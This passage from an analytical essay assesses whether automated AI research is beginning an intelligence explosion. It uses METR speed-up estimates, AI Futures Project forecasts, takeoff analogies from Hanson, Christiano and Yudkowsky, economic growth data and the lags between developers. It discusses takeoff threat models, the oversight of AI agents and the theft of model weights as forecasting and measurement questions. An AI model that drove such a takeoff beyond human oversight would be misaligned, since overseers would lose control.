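If one takes the pile analogy literally, the speed-up also gives a value for the multiplication factor, k. Below the threshold, progress runs at 1/(1 − k) times the human pace, so a speed-up of 1.7 means k is about 0.4, well short of the critical value of 1.

Fermi plotted a ratio that falls to zero at the critical point. The same method works here with the reciprocal of the speed-up, which equals 1 − k. Lifland and colleagues use a speed-up of 1.2 for May 2026, which gives a k of 0.17. The table is based on straight lines from the May value to three possible values for November. The first and last come from the ends of the range that METR said wouldn't surprise it, and all three assume that 80% of the acceleration is due to AI.

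| Total acceleration | Speed-up due to AI | k in November 2026 | Time until the line reaches k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 0.19 | 15 years |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 0.42 | 14 months |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 5 months |

Fermi's method is almost useless here, though it was accurate to within a layer or two for his pile. He measured the pile repeatedly as it grew, while each of these lines has only two points, both of them estimates. We also have no good reason to expect a straight line, since the last research tasks may be the hardest to automate.

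Hanson's picture of one steady rate replacing another fits the data about as well, but partly because METR compared average rates before and after a single date. A year of scores is too little to tell whether the new rate is steady or still rising. If a new growth mode is starting, it is at a very early stage, since the pace has only doubled, while farming and industry brought jumps of 60-fold or more. These increases aren't strictly comparable, though, because points on a capability index aren't units of output.

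### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts considerably in response to METR's report. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. All its forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

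The change is large even for this year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had just moved his median date for fully automated programming, an easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
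| Extend staff's own estimates of their productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

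The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from one company. The last method is also questionable because it keeps runs that had a very low probability under the model, and the forecasters reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong. Those runs may match the present speed-up for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match the lower speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

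The dates depend little on the choice of analogy. The straight-line method assumes that progress stays at its recent pace, like a growth mode, while the full model lets automation speed it up further. Their dates are only five to seven months apart. The analogies differ far more on what happens after AI takes over the research.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and more than a dozen academics and policy researchers, estimates that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. This assumes that r, the returns to software research, stays at recent estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, that no other bottleneck appears, and that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6. If doubling them raised it only 1.5-fold, with the same r, the tenfold increase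 would take about three years.

### What companies could measure

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It considers existing evidence insufficient and calls for companies to collect more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen measures and recommends using several together because no single one is reliable.

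Three of these would be especially useful for testing the analogies. The number of researchers and how they spend their time would show how much of the loop still depends on people. The division of computing power between experiments, training and AI researchers would help settle how much chips limit progress. The third is the share of R&D spending that goes to capital, mainly chips, rather than salaries. This share should rise if AI replaces research labour.

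Chan and colleagues also want to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether people can still oversee the work. A single growth rate doesn't measure either. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish three measures: how much of its R&D is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power.

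Tests of AI ability are becoming less useful at a time when they matter more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview handled tasks of at least sixteen hours, which is near the limit of what its tests could measure.

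Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, has no such ceiling. OpenAI published its trend in November, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Loss has fallen over time at both companies. But the measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A speed-up that came mostly from that stage would barely affect pretraining loss.

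### World output and Nordhaus's tests

Economic growth shows no comparable change. The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output grew by a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, and US output by between 2% and 3%. At 3.2% a year, output grows by 13% in four years and takes 22 years to double. Christiano's slow takeoff requires output to double in four years, and in Hanson's next growth mode it would double within weeks or months. Yudkowsky agreed that growth of 10% a year would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, but even that is about three times the present rate.

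Both analogies are compatible with ordinary growth before a takeoff, so these figures don't support one over the other. They also barely cover the period since the acceleration reported by METR began in October 2025, and full-year figures for 2026 don't exist yet.

Combined with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, though, present growth fits poorly with Christiano's expectation of a slow takeoff. If world output grew by 3% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2028, then doubled in 2029, it would have grown by only 77% in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. If superhuman AI does arrive in 2027, a slow takeoff by his definition would need several more years before the first year in which output doubles. Regulation, construction and slow adoption might well cause such a delay.

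William Nordhaus, an economist who won the Nobel prize for his work on climate change, looked for earlier signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that computing can cause explosive growth only if it can replace other inputs, above all labour, easily enough. If it can, several things should change together:

- Productivity growth should speed up.
- A rising share of income should go to the owners of capital instead of to workers.
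- Capital should grow faster than output.
- Computers and software should make up a growing share of capital.

Most of his tests failed on the data he had. Capital's share of income had risen, as the theory requires, but so slowly that he thought a singularity was probably about a century away. At half a percentage point a year, for instance, capital's share would take 80 years to rise from 40% to 80%.

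Nordhaus's tests suit this question better than measuring output alone, because they cover the mechanism as well as the result. They correspond most closely to Davidson's account, in which machine labour removes the limit that human labour places on growth. But Nordhaus's data end before AI could do much office work or research, and capital's share can rise for unrelated reasons, such as higher profits in industries with little competition. Chan and colleagues propose tracking capital's share of AI R&D spending, which would be a similar test in the industry where the change should appear first.

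AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than the economy. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Part of this acceleration arises because the total, as in Hanson's model, is a sum of exponentials with different growth rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if each company's growth rate stays the same. Anthropic had less than half of the revenue when Todd wrote, so this effect could produce at most 7-fold growth. The rest must be due to faster growth within companies or to chance variation over a few months.

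Revenue growth on this scale could raise world output quite suddenly. If AI sales started at 0.1% of world output, grew 8-fold a year and consisted entirely of additional output, they would add 0.7% to world output in the first year, 6% in the second and 42% in the third. If they grew 3-fold a year, they would add less than 2% in the third year. A smooth trend in AI revenue could therefore produce what looks like a sharp break in economic growth, which makes world output a late indicator of that trend.

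### The gap between developers

Developers' leads in public models are still short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a May 2026 finding by Edwards and Emberson that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed models by four months.

The gap varies by ability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. These gaps are still much closer to what Hanson expected in 2008, when he argued that innovations leak, than to a single project leaving everyone else far behind.

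The measured leads don't show that followers could keep up on their own. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This spreads abilities quickly, as Hanson would expect, but it works only while the leader lets others use its model. If a company kept its best system for its own research, rivals would have to rediscover its methods, hire its staff or steal from it. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, if a company trained one soon.

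The public gap is also an underestimate because it leaves out unreleased models. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, a rival that is four months behind in public is eight months behind in fact, unless it has an unreleased model of its own. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic evidently believes that it has valuable secrets, which supports Yudkowsky, and that rivals could use them if they leaked, which supports Hanson.

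METR's figures for all developers are weak evidence that Anthropic is pulling ahead. If all developers had once progressed at the same pace, and progress were now 1.9 times as fast at Anthropic and 1.4 times as fast in the field as a whole, Anthropic would gain half a year of progress at the old pace every year. The evidence is weak because METR's explanations for the difference include flaws in the comparison.

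If progress speeds up, a developer that stays the same number of months behind the leader also falls further behind in ability. At the three-month doubling time Forethought estimated in 2025, a developer four months behind has about 40% of the leader's effective compute, and it would have less if doubling were faster. So although the short gaps of 2026 are good evidence that know-how spreads within months, they would rule out a local takeoff only if copying sped up along with research.
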